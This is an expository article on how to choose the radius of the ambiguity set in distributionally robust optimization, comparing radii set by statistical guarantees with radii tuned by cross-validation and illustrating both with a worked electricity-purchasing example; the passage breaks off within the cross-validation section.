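# Choosing the radius in distributionally robust optimization: cross-validation versus statistical guarantees

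## What the radius of an ambiguity set controls

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for making decisions when the relevant probabilities are known only from limited data. The decision-maker considers every probability distribution close enough to the data, calculates each decision's average loss under the distribution that is worst for it, and picks the decision with the lowest worst-case loss. The method comes from operations research and has spread into statistics and machine learning. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

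The radius, ε, sets how close to the data a distribution must be to belong to the ambiguity set. Scarf's approach had no radius. He admitted every distribution with the right mean and variance, including some that ample data would rule out. Later researchers measured distance from the data instead, so they could enlarge or shrink the set by changing ε.

### A decision made on n observations

Suppose a factory needs one unit of electricity a day. The manager can buy it under contract at a fixed price of 10 or on the spot market, where the price changes daily. She has four past spot prices: 6, 8, 10 and 12. They average 9, so the spot market looks cheaper by 1.

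In general terms, x is the decision, ξ is the uncertain quantity (a number or a vector), and h(x, ξ) is the resulting cost. The data come from a source distribution P that nobody observes directly. The manager would like to minimise the expected cost under P, but she can only compute the average cost over her n observations. This average is the expected cost under the empirical distribution, which gives each observation probability 1/n. Minimising it is called the sample average approximation. For the factory, this method selects the spot market, with an average cost of 9.

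That 9 is probably too low, even if the data are good. Suppose the true mean spot price is 10, the same as the contract price. Then the manager will pay 10 on average whatever she does. But the cost she reports is the lower of 10 and the sample average. If the four observed prices average more than 10, she signs the contract and reports 10, and if they average less, she buys on the spot market and reports that average. She never reports more than 10, so over many possible datasets her report is too low on average.

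Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short general proof. For a decision fixed in advance, the sample average is correct on average, because errors in the two directions cancel across datasets. The minimum does not have this property, since the minimising decision can change with each dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_x \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(x,\xi_i)\Big] \;\le\; \min_x \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(x,\xi_i)\Big] \;=\; \min_x \mathbb{E}_P[h(x,\xi)].$$

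So the reported cost is, on average, no higher than the best achievable cost. The true cost of the chosen decision is never lower than the best achievable cost. The gap between the reported cost and the true cost is the disappointment that follows the decision.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its usual name in decision analysis. In one of its examples, restated here for costs, three options all have a true cost of zero, and the analyst estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The lowest of the three estimates averages about −0.85, which is below the true cost of every option. Statisticians call much the same effect overfitting, and people in finance call it error maximisation.

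### The min-max problem

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the average cost with a worst case:

$$\min_x \; \max_{Q \in B_\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)].$$

Here B with subscript ε is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions within ε of the empirical distribution. It helps to picture a game. The decision-maker moves first and picks x. An imaginary adversary then picks the distribution Q in the set that makes x most expensive. The value of the game is the certificate, which the decision-maker reports as an upper bound on what her decision will really cost. If the ambiguity set contains the source distribution, the bound holds, because the true expected cost is then one of the values over which the adversary maximised. (How large ε must be for this to happen with a chosen probability is a matter for theorems that come later.)

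The most common way to measure distance in this literature is the Wasserstein distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, define it as

$$W(Q_1,Q_2) = \inf_{\pi} \int \|\xi_1-\xi_2\| \, d\pi(\xi_1,\xi_2),$$

where π ranges over all joint distributions whose two marginals are Q₁ and Q₂. Each π is a transport plan. If one distribution is a pile of dirt and the other is the shape the pile should take, the distance is the least work that does the job, with work counted as mass times distance moved. This version, in which the distance enters without a power, is the 1-Wasserstein distance.

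A Wasserstein ball of radius ε gives the adversary a transport budget. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can raise all four spot prices by 0.5, or raise just one by 2, since each has probability 1/4. The adversary can also move 1% of the probability up by 50. The budget limits the product of probability mass and distance moved, but not either factor alone. The ball therefore includes distributions, both discrete and continuous, that put probability on prices nobody has observed, including rare and ruinous ones.

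The main alternative is the divergence ball. Here the adversary must keep the observed points and may only change their weights. If he gives point i the weight wᵢ, his constraint is that the average of φ(n·wᵢ) over the n points stays below ε, where φ is a convex function that equals zero at 1. Different choices of φ give different divergences, of which the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the best known. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe what he does with this freedom: he puts more weight on points with above-average cost and less on the others. For a small radius and a smooth φ, the worst case is roughly

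$$\text{average cost} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2\varepsilon}{\varphi''(1)}\,\text{variance of the cost}}.$$

No reweighting of the prices 6, 8, 10 and 12 can produce a price of 13. For the same reason, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, a Kullback-Leibler ball around the empirical distribution contains the source distribution with probability zero if the source is continuous. A large enough Wasserstein ball can contain it. The two kinds of radius are also in different units, so their values can't be compared directly. From here on, "radius" means the radius of a Wasserstein ball unless otherwise stated.

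### The radius as the weight of a penalty

Maximising over infinitely many distributions sounds hopeless, but in one important case the answer fits on a line. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that if the cost is convex in ξ, and ξ can take any value in the whole space, then

$$\max_{Q \in B_\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(x,\xi_i) + \varepsilon\,\kappa(x),$$

where κ(x) is the steepness of the cost: the greatest rate at which it can rise as ξ moves. The worst case is the average cost plus a penalty, and the radius is the weight on the penalty.

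An adversary with a transport budget of ε cannot raise the expected cost by more than ε times the steepest slope, even when the cost is not convex. When the cost is convex, the adversary can get arbitrarily close to this bound. A convex cost may be flat near the data, but it approaches its steepest slope far away in some direction, and the adversary can stay within any budget by moving a small enough amount of probability there.

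Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with a single observation at 0 and a cost of max(0, ξ − 1). Suppose ε = 0.5. The adversary can use the whole budget by moving 1% of the probability to 50, which gives an expected cost of 0.01 × 49 = 0.49. Moving 0.1% to 500 instead gives 0.499. The expected cost can get arbitrarily close to 0.5, which is ε times the steepness of 1, but no distribution reaches it, so the "max" in these formulas is, strictly speaking, a supremum. The example also shows why the theorem needs unbounded support. If ξ could never exceed 50, the adversary could achieve at most 0.49, and the formula would give only an upper bound.

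If the factory buys on the spot market, its cost equals the price, so the steepness is 1 and the worst-case cost is 9 + ε. Under the contract, its cost is 10 at any price, so the steepness is 0 and the worst-case cost is 10.

| ε | Spot market, worst case | Contract, worst case | Robust choice | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | Spot market | 9 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | Spot market | 9.5 |
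| 1 | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | Contract | 10 |

The decision changes at ε = 1, where the penalty equals the spot market's advantage in the data. Below ε = 1, increasing the radius changes only the certificate.

In some problems, a larger radius raises the estimated cost without changing the decision. This happens when every decision has the same steepness, because the penalty then adds the same amount to the cost of each option and leaves their ranking unchanged. Scarf's stock-ordering problem is an example when the support is unbounded, because the maximum rate at which the cost responds to a change in demand is the same for every order quantity. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the robust problem and the sample average approximation then have the same solutions for every radius, and they suggest this may explain why the sample average approximation does surprisingly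 well on such problems. A positive radius therefore does not necessarily make a decision more robust, since it can change the decision only when the options differ in steepness.

The penalty form also connects the radius to norm regularisation, which most statisticians already use to reduce overfitting by discouraging large coefficients. Suppose a linear model with coefficients θ is fitted with a standard classification loss, such as the logistic loss, and the adversary can move the input variables but not the labels. The worst-case loss is then the average loss plus ε times a norm of θ, as Blanchet and colleagues explain in their review. Tuning the regularisation weight in such a model is therefore, in effect, tuning the radius of an ambiguity set.

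### The two extremes

When ε = 0, the ambiguity set contains only the empirical distribution, so the robust problem reduces to the sample average approximation and does nothing to mitigate the optimizer's curse.

When the radius is large, the penalty outweighs the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn analysed this case for an investor who splits her capital among ten assets. She minimises the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. This objective is piecewise linear in the asset returns, and its steepest piece has a slope of 1 + 10/0.2 = 51 times the portfolio weights. If distances are measured in the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute changes in the ten returns), the steepness is 51 times the largest weight, because the adversary does the most damage by changing the return of the asset in which the investor holds the most.

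An investor who puts everything into one asset thus faces a penalty of 51ε. If she spreads her money evenly, the largest weight is 10% and the penalty is 5.1ε. As ε grows, differences in average return matter less relative to the penalty, and the optimal portfolio approaches the one that minimizes the largest weight by holding 10% in each asset. The general result covers any p-norm with finite p, provided that returns can take any value or are limited only by a loss of 100%. Past some finite radius, the robust portfolio is exactly equal-weighted.

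Their simulations show the same drift. They drew datasets of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, solved the problem over a range of radii, and averaged the weights over 200 runs. As the radius grew, the weights moved towards 10% each, even though the expected return rose from 3% for the first asset to 30% for the tenth, with risk rising alongside. An investor with a very large radius would hold the same portfolio whatever data she had, much as the factory manager signs the contract at any radius above 1.

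### Two jobs for one number

Why would a decision-maker want a positive radius at all? Blanchet and colleagues separate two reasons why a decision may disappoint after she has made it. One is overfitting: the empirical distribution differs from the source distribution because n is finite. The other is distribution shift: the target distribution, under which she will use the decision, differs from the source distribution that generated her data. (They assign a further problem, data that errors or outliers had already corrupted before the decision, to the separate field of robust statistics.)

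The radius ε can represent either of two quantities, which respond differently to more data. The min-max formula is the same for both, so you can't tell from it which one is meant. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues interpret ε as the largest estimation error the decision-maker wants to protect against. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) interpret it as the largest departure from the source distribution that the decision-maker considers plausible.

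Suppose the government puts a tax of 3 on every spot purchase of electricity. Each price rises by 3, so the target distribution lies at a Wasserstein distance of 3 from the source distribution. The ambiguity set is centred on the empirical distribution, so a radius that is certain to reach the target has to cover both the distance from the empirical distribution to the source and the distance from the source to the target. The first distance is the manager's estimation error, which becomes negligible as she collects more prices, but the second stays at 3 however many she has.

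A radius that shrinks to zero as n grows can therefore protect against overfitting, but in the long run it cannot protect against a sizable shift in the distribution. Li and colleagues observe that most existing statistical guarantees for the method require such a radius. In their view, those guarantees therefore describe a tool against overfitting, not a way to handle sizable shifts. This is awkward because many people adopt the method out of concern that the distribution will change.

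### Out-of-sample cost and cost under shift

The phrase "out of sample" causes much confusion. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use it for the expected cost of a decision on a new observation, drawn independently of the training data but from the same distribution. In what follows, out-of-sample cost likewise means cost under this source distribution. Blanchet and colleagues, however, allow the "out-of-sample environment" to differ from the source, so readers have to check which distribution an author means.

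Li and colleagues keep the two apart by writing down two criteria for a decision x̂ learned from source data, where S is the source distribution and T the target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}[h(\hat{x},\xi)] - \min_x \mathbb{E}_{S}[h(x,\xi)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{T}[h(\hat{x},\xi)] - \min_x \mathbb{E}_{T}[h(x,\xi)].$$

A decision's excess cost under a distribution is how much more it costs than the best decision for that distribution. Excess cost under the source distribution and excess cost under the target can rank two radii in opposite orders. Suppose the true mean spot price is 9 before the tax (the source) and 12 after it (the target), while the contract price stays at 10. A manager who used ε = 0.5 buys on the spot market, so her excess cost is 0 under the source and 2 under the target. A manager who used ε = 2 signs the contract, so her excess cost is 1 under the source and 0 under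 the target.

A decision-maker can take the radius ε from a theorem that guarantees the ambiguity set contains the source distribution with high probability, or she can tune it on held-out data. Tuning usually gives a much smaller radius and often a lower out-of-sample cost. Which method should she use, and how much does a radius tuned on data from the source distribution still protect her if the distribution changes?

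## Radii set by a statistical guarantee

A manager who wants a valid certificate can choose a radius large enough that the ambiguity set contains the source distribution, the one that generated the data, with, say, 95% probability. To calculate this radius, she needs to know how far the empirical distribution of n observations is likely to be from the source distribution.

### From a concentration bound to a radius

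Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved a bound on this distance, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turned it into a radius. They assume that the source distribution P has light tails, meaning that for some exponent a > 1,

$$A = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp(\|\xi\|^a)\big] < \infty.$$

Extreme values must then be exponentially rare. Any bounded quantity meets the condition, and so does a normal distribution. An exponential distribution does not, because a must exceed 1. Heavy-tailed distributions also fail, though Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that they cause problems for the sample average approximation too, since the average cost may not converge to the expected cost.

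Suppose ξ has d components, with d ≠ 2. For any ε up to 1, the bound is

$$\Pr\{W(P,\hat P_n) \ge \varepsilon\} \;\le\; c_1 \exp\!\big(-c_2\, n\, \varepsilon^{\max\{d,2\}}\big),$$

where P̂ₙ is the empirical distribution. For ε above 1, the exponent on ε becomes a, and a slightly more complicated formula covers d = 2. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, A and d.

The left side is the probability, over random datasets, that a ball of radius ε misses the source distribution. The manager chooses the failure probability β that she will accept, say 5%, and sets the right side equal to it. Taking logarithms gives c₂nε^max{d,2} = log(c₁/β), and solving for ε gives the radius:

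$$\varepsilon_n(\beta) = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/\max\{d,2\}}.$$

This formula applies when n is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂, which is exactly when it gives a radius of 1 or less. For smaller n, the outer exponent is 1/a instead.

The ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β, and when it does, the certificate is valid. The certificate's reliability is therefore at least 1 − β at every sample size, not only in the limit. When the ball contains P, the worst-case cost of every other decision is also a valid bound. Kuhn and colleagues stress that the guarantee doesn't depend on how complicated the cost function or the set of decisions is. The manager could rewrite her objective after seeing the data, and the guarantee would still hold.

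The result assumes that the n observations are independent draws from a single distribution, and that the same distribution will determine what the decision later costs. Spot prices on successive days are probably not independent. A new tax on spot purchases would change the distribution, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The manager also needs values for a and A, which are properties of a distribution she doesn't know, and for c₁ and c₂, which researchers rarely have in usable form.

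A valid certificate can still be useless. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a cost equal to ξ² when every observation is 0. With any positive ε, the adversary can move a probability of ε/ρ to the point ρ, which raises the expected cost to ερ. Since ρ can be arbitrarily large, the certificate is infinite at every positive radius. For costs that grow this fast, researchers usually switch to the 2-Wasserstein distance, the square root of the least average squared distance that probability must move, which penalizes long moves more heavily. If the manager lets β shrink as n grows, for instance as exp(−√n), the radius still tends to zero. Her certificate then converges to the best achievable cost, provided the cost grows at most linearly and satisfies a mild continuity condition.

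### What dimension does to the radius

For d above 2, the radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). For an investor with ten assets, d = 10, and the table compares the resulting rate, n^(−1/10), with n^(−1/2), the rate at which the error of an ordinary average shrinks.

| n | n^(−1/10) | n^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.058 |
| 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.23 | 0.00058 |

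Increasing the data a hundredfold, from 30 observations to 3,000, cuts n^(−1/10) by little more than a third and n^(−1/2) by 90%. To halve her radius, the investor needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, whereas she would need only four times as much if the radius shrank at the rate n^(−1/2).

Greater confidence, by contrast, requires only a slightly larger radius, because β enters the formula only through a logarithm raised to the power 1/10. If c₁ were 1, cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.5% would enlarge the radius by 6%.

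No proof could improve the rate in general. Fournier and Guillin consider a uniform distribution on a d-dimensional cube, which they divide into about n small cubes with sides proportional to n^(−1/d). If n observations fall at random into these small cubes, about 37% of them stay empty on average. Much of the probability in an empty cube lies at a distance of order n^(−1/d) from the nearest observation, and any transport plan must move it at least that far. In ten dimensions, even 3,000 observations leave most of the cube far from any of them.

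The distance shrinks faster for some distributions. If ξ takes only two values, it shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Another case is data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as the returns of ten assets nearly would if two or three common factors drove them. But the investor would have to know that her source distribution has such a structure before she could use the smaller radius.

The constants are a further problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write that c₁ and c₂ could be extracted from Fournier and Guillin's proof, but that the resulting ball would be larger than necessary. Fournier later derived explicit constants in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (2022). Kuhn and colleagues refer readers to that paper for c₁ and c₂, although it bounds the average distance, not the probability of a large one. For data in a ten-dimensional ball of diameter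 1, with Euclidean distance, the bound on the average is 5.73·n^(−1/10), which is about 2.6 at n = 3,000. Two distributions on a set of diameter 1 can be at most 1 apart, so the bound is uninformative until n exceeds about 38 million.

When the data have a bounded range, a bound on the average distance is enough to set a radius. Replacing one observation changes the distance by at most D/n, where D is the diameter of the range, so McDiarmid's inequality (a standard bound for functions that no single observation can change by much) gives

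$$W(P,\hat P_n) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,W(P,\hat P_n) + D\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − β. In the ten-dimensional example with β = 5%, the second term is only 0.02 at n = 3,000. Nearly all of the radius pays for the average distance and almost none of it for bad luck.

The factory manager's problem is much easier because a single price has d = 1. Suppose she knows that the spot price always lies between 0 and 20. Fournier's bound on the average distance is then 20 × 2.42/√n, the second term is 24.5/√n at β = 5%, and the radius is their sum, about 73/√n. With four observed prices, the radius is about 36, which is larger than the full range of possible prices. If she collects more prices and they still average 9, against 10 under the contract, the robust choice switches to the spot market once ε falls below 1. That requires about 5,300 daily prices, or more than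 14 years of data.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this kind of radius over-conservative for three reasons. The constants are loose, so the ball fails to contain the source distribution far less often than the stated β. The certificate may be valid even when the ball does not contain that distribution. And the formula uses only the number of data points, not their values. They advise setting the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping (resampling the data) instead.

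### Protecting only what the decision depends on

The certificate can be valid even when the ball misses the source distribution, which allows a different kind of guarantee. The factory's cost under the contract is certain, and its expected cost on the spot market depends only on the mean price. The certificate of 9 + ε is therefore valid whenever the true mean is at most 9 + ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the required ε as 24.5/√n, again at β = 5%. The manager now needs about 600 prices to get the radius below 1, compared with 5,300 before. She no longer knows whether the ball contains the source distribution, but the guarantee on the certificate doesn't require it to.

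This saves only a constant factor in one dimension, but in ten dimensions it changes the rate, because the error in a mean shrinks as n^(−1/2) however many components ξ has. Kuhn and colleagues describe work that uses the same idea to reduce the radius to order n^(−1/2) for linear prediction, where the model depends on the data only through a one-dimensional projection.

### Chi-squared calibration of divergence balls

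The saving is easiest to calculate for divergence balls. Since such a ball around the data can't contain a continuous source distribution, suppose that ξ takes one of K values. As n grows, 2n/φ″(1) times the divergence between the source and empirical distributions approaches a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of K − 1 squared independent standard normal variables). Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, who helped to introduce these ambiguity sets in 2013, accordingly used the radius

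$$\varepsilon = \frac{\varphi''(1)}{2n}\, q,$$

where q is the 1 − β quantile of that distribution. The ball then contains the source distribution with a probability that approaches 1 − β.

Inserting this ε into the small-radius approximation of the worst-case cost gives

$$\text{average cost} + \sqrt{q}\,\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the cost}}{n}},$$

which is √q standard errors above the average. With K = 100 and β = 5%, q is 123 and the certificate lies 11 standard errors above the average cost. A textbook 95% confidence interval for a mean extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

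The 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom is 3.84, the square of 1.96. Lam (2019) proved that this much smaller quantile is enough for a more modest guarantee when the ball is likelihood-based, and Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2021) extended the result to a broader class of divergences. Each distribution in the ball has a best achievable cost. As Kuhn and colleagues report the results, the interval from the lowest to the highest of these costs contains the best achievable cost under the source distribution with a probability that approaches 1 − β.

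One degree of freedom is enough because the best achievable cost is a single number. To bracket it, the ball only has to allow for the combination of errors that changes it, rather than for errors in all K − 1 free probabilities at once, as it must to contain the source distribution. With K = 100, the radius is 32 times smaller, and the ball practically never contains the source distribution, since a chi-squared variable with 99 degrees of freedom would have to fall below 3.84. The result also covers continuous source distributions.

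This guarantee is weaker than the classical one in two ways. It holds only in the limit of large n, though He and Lam have since derived corrections for smaller samples. It also concerns the best achievable cost, and the manager's decision may cost more. In smooth problems the extra cost is of order 1/n, which is small compared with the interval's width, which is of order n^(−1/2).

### The Wasserstein profile method

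Blanchet, Kang and Murthy found that a smaller radius also suffices for Wasserstein balls. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) explain the method in a tutorial, *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*. They object that choosing the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution ignores the cost function. They instead require the ball to contain at least one distribution, not necessarily the true one, under which the truly optimal decision x\* is optimal.

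Suppose the cost is smooth and convex in x. A decision x is then optimal under a distribution Q when the average gradient of the cost is zero, that is, when no small change in x would lower the expected cost. The Wasserstein profile function measures how far one must move the data to make a given x optimal:

$$R_n(x) = \min_Q \big\{ W_2(\hat P_n, Q) \;:\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla_x h(x,\xi)] = 0 \big\},$$

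where W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance.

Suppose the manager wants the price forecast with the lowest expected squared error, which under any distribution is the mean. Her data are 6, 8, 10 and 12, and the true mean is 10. The smallest change to the data that makes 10 the optimal forecast is to raise every price by 1, giving 7, 9, 11 and 13. The profile function at the true optimum therefore equals 1. A ball of radius 1 meets the condition, even if the actual price distribution has a quite different shape and lies outside the ball.

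In general, the ball contains a suitable distribution exactly when Rₙ(x\*) ≤ ε. The smallest radius that achieves this with probability 1 − β is therefore the 1 − β quantile of Rₙ(x\*). The manager doesn't know x\*, but she can approximate this quantile. At the true optimum the expected gradient is zero, and by the central limit theorem its sample average differs from zero by an amount of order n^(−1/2). Moving each observation by a distance of order n^(−1/2) is enough to cancel the difference. The tutorial proves that n·Rₙ(x\*)² converges to a distribution that one can estimate from the data. If η is the 1 − β quantile of this limit, the radius is

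$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\eta/n}.$$

(The tutorial states its radius as a squared distance, so its order of 1/n corresponds to n^(−1/2) here.)

To calculate η, the manager first solves the sample average problem and computes the gradient of the cost at each observation. She then estimates the covariance of these gradients and simulates normal vectors with that covariance. She converts each vector into a value of the limiting variable, using a formula that depends on the cost, and takes the quantile of these values. She needs no held-out data and solves the robust problem only once.

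For the price forecast, the radius at β = 5% is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the price, divided by √n. If she forecasts ten uncorrelated prices together, each with a standard deviation of 1, the radius is 4.28/√n, or 0.078 at n = 3,000. Adding dimensions raises the constant, but the radius still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The method even handles some regressions with more predictors than observations. Blanchet and colleagues apply it to linear regression with a suitable transport cost, for which the robust problem is the same as the square-root lasso, a well-known method that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. The profile method gives a penalty weight of

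$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{2d}\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Going from 10 predictors to 1,000 raises this weight by only 45% at β = 5%. Statisticians had already arrived at the same choice by a different route, which is some evidence that the criterion is sensible.

The smaller radius gives the manager a confidence region for the best decision. Each distribution in the ball has its own optimal decision, and the set of these decisions contains x\* with a probability that approaches 1 − β. This does not by itself make the certificate an upper bound on cost, although Blanchet and colleagues note that one can derive bounds on the optimal value from the same method. The result also requires a smooth cost and, in its standard form, an optimum in the interior of the feasible set. It is a large-sample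 result, which holds as n grows with the dimension fixed. Gao objects in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that people often turn to robust optimization precisely because they have few observations for the dimension of their problem.

The tutorial also shows how the radius affects the decision in smooth problems, where the error in the sample average decision shrinks as n^(−1/2). If ε shrinks at the same rate, so does the error in the robust decision. The robust decision is then pulled slightly towards decisions whose cost is less sensitive to ξ. If ε shrinks more slowly, the error in the robust decision generally shrinks only as fast as ε. With a radius of order n^(−1/10), the investor therefore needs 1,024 times the data to halve her error. If ε shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the robust decision soon becomes indistinguishable from the sample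 average one.

### Finite-sample bounds without the slow rate

Gao gives a finite-sample guarantee on cost with a radius of order n^(−1/2), under a somewhat stricter tail assumption than the classical one. For the 1-Wasserstein distance, the expectation of exp(b‖ξ‖²) must be finite for some b > 0, so the tails can be no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The cost must also have a finite steepness κ(x).

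The argument starts with one decision x, fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h(x,\xi)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(x,\xi_i) + \sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}\;\kappa(x),$$

where the constant τ describes the tails of P. The right side is the penalty form of the worst-case cost, with ε = √(τt/n). No power of 1/d appears, because the bound concerns the average of a single cost function and not the whole distribution. For data with a range of diameter D, one can take τ = 2D². The factory's radius is then 49/√n at β = 5%, about twice what Hoeffding's inequality gives.

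But a robust optimizer picks x after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all candidate decisions at once. With 1,000 candidates, the manager can divide her 5% failure probability equally among them. This raises t from 3.0 to 9.9 and the radius by a factor of about 1.8. For a continuous decision with k adjustable parameters, Gao covers the set of decisions with a fine grid and applies the same argument to the grid points. The logarithm of their number is proportional to k·log n, which leads to

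$$\varepsilon \;\approx\; \text{constant}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{k \log n}{n}}.$$

Using a grid adds an error of order 1/n to the guarantee. With high probability, the true expected cost of every decision is at most its worst-case cost plus this error, which soon becomes small compared with the radius as n grows. In one of Gao's examples, a retailer sets order quantities as a linear function of product and customer data, and the radius grows with the square root of the number of features.

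A finer measure of the decision set's complexity removes the explicit dependence on k in some problems. For linear prediction with Euclidean distance, neither Gao's radius nor the remainder contains the dimension. The radius can still depend on the dimension indirectly, because the constants depend on the typical size of the input vector. A vector of d independent inputs, each with variance 1, has an average squared length of d, so the radius grows with √d. It stays constant only if the total size of the inputs stays bounded as their number grows. Even so, a factor of √d is mild compared with a rate of n^(−1/d).

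Because of the remainder, the worst-case cost alone is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true cost. Gao shows that in linear prediction a slightly larger radius can compensate for the remainder, as long as the coefficient vector is not too close to zero. In 2023, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick proved a more general result. Under their conditions, and for quite general classes of models, the worst-case cost at a radius of order n^(−1/2) is an upper bound on the true cost with high probability, with no remainder. Their result also covers Wasserstein problems with an added entropy term, which some researchers use because they are easier to solve.

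These bounds come closest to giving the manager the guarantee that the classical radius was meant to provide. They hold at finite n and concern the cost of the decision she takes. However, she can no longer freely change her cost function afterwards, because the radius now depends on the set of cost functions she considered. The bounds also still contain unknown constants. To turn "of order n^(−1/2)" into a number, she needs τ, which she can rarely learn from the data without further assumptions.

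### A radius that need not shrink

All the calculations so far keep the failure probability β fixed, or nearly so, as the data accumulate. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead require it to fall exponentially with the sample size n, as e^(−εn). Under this requirement, the right radius is ε for every n, a result that Kuhn and colleagues describe in their survey.

The reasoning uses Sanov's theorem. Suppose again that ξ takes finitely many values. If the source distribution is P, the probability that the data end up looking like some other distribution P′ is about e^(−nD), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P′ from P. If the divergence of the observed data from a candidate source distribution is less than ε, that candidate had a probability greater than e^(−εn) of producing data like these, so the manager can't ignore it. She can ignore candidates for which the divergence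 is greater than ε, and the rest form a ball of radius ε. Unlike the reweighting sets discussed above, this ball lets the adversary put some probability on outcomes that the manager has never observed, because it uses the divergence of the data from the candidate rather than the reverse.

As n grows, the resulting certificate is the least conservative of the bounds whose failure probability decays at the required rate. Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn extended the approach to some kinds of dependent data, such as observations from a Markov process, where each value depends on the one before.

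With ε = 0.01, the failure probability is about 5% at n = 300 and about one in ten trillion at n = 3,000. Few managers need that much certainty, and holding ε fixed to get it keeps the certificate roughly 0.14 standard deviations of the cost above the average cost, however much data arrives. The certificate therefore never converges to the best achievable cost. If the manager instead holds the failure probability at 5%, the same formula gives ε = 3.0/n, which is of the same order as the 1.92/n from the chi-squared quantile with one degree of freedom when φ″(1) = 1. Bennouna and Van Parys studied the cases in between, where the failure probability falls more slowly than exponentially. In those cases the radius can shrink and the certificate can converge.

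The derivation of a constant radius assumes that the distribution generating the data also determines the cost of the decision, so the radius is not calculated to protect against distribution shift. The manager sets ε according to how quickly she wants her risk of disappointment to vanish, regardless of how far she expects the distribution to move.

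## Radii set by held-out data

The factory manager can use held-out data to choose a radius without knowing the constants in the theorems. She solves the robust problem for several radii on part of her data, then picks the radius whose solution performs best on the rest. Blanchet and colleagues call this kind of tuning the most popular approach in practice.

### Holdout and k-fold cross-validation

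The simplest procedure is the holdout method. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe it, the manager takes these steps:

1. List the candidate radii. Their own experiments used 28 of them: zero, and every one-digit multiple of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.
2. Split the data at random, for example into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
3. Solve the robust problem on the training data once for each candidate.
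4. Calculate the average cost of each resulting decision on the validation data.
5. Adopt the decision with the lowest average, and report its certificate.

The final decision rests on only 80% of the data. In k-fold cross-validation, every observation serves for both training and validation:

1. Divide the data into k folds of equal size.
2. Hold out each fold in turn, solve the robust problem on the other folds for every candidate radius, and calculate the average cost on the held-out fold.
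3. Combine the results into a single radius.
4. Solve the robust problem again with this radius, using all n observations.

Researchers carry out the third step in two ways. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the best radius for each fold and average these k radii. In *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020) instead average each candidate radius's cost over all folds and select the radius with the lowest average.

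The two versions can disagree on the four spot prices 6, 8, 10 and 12. Suppose the manager tries radii of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and holds out one price at a time. When she holds out 12, the other prices average 8, so the worst-case cost of the spot market is 8 + ε. The contract costs 10, so if ties go to the spot market, she buys there at the first three radii and pays 12. She signs the contract only at ε = 3. The table shows what she pays in each case.

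| Held-out price | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | any |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 9 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10 | |

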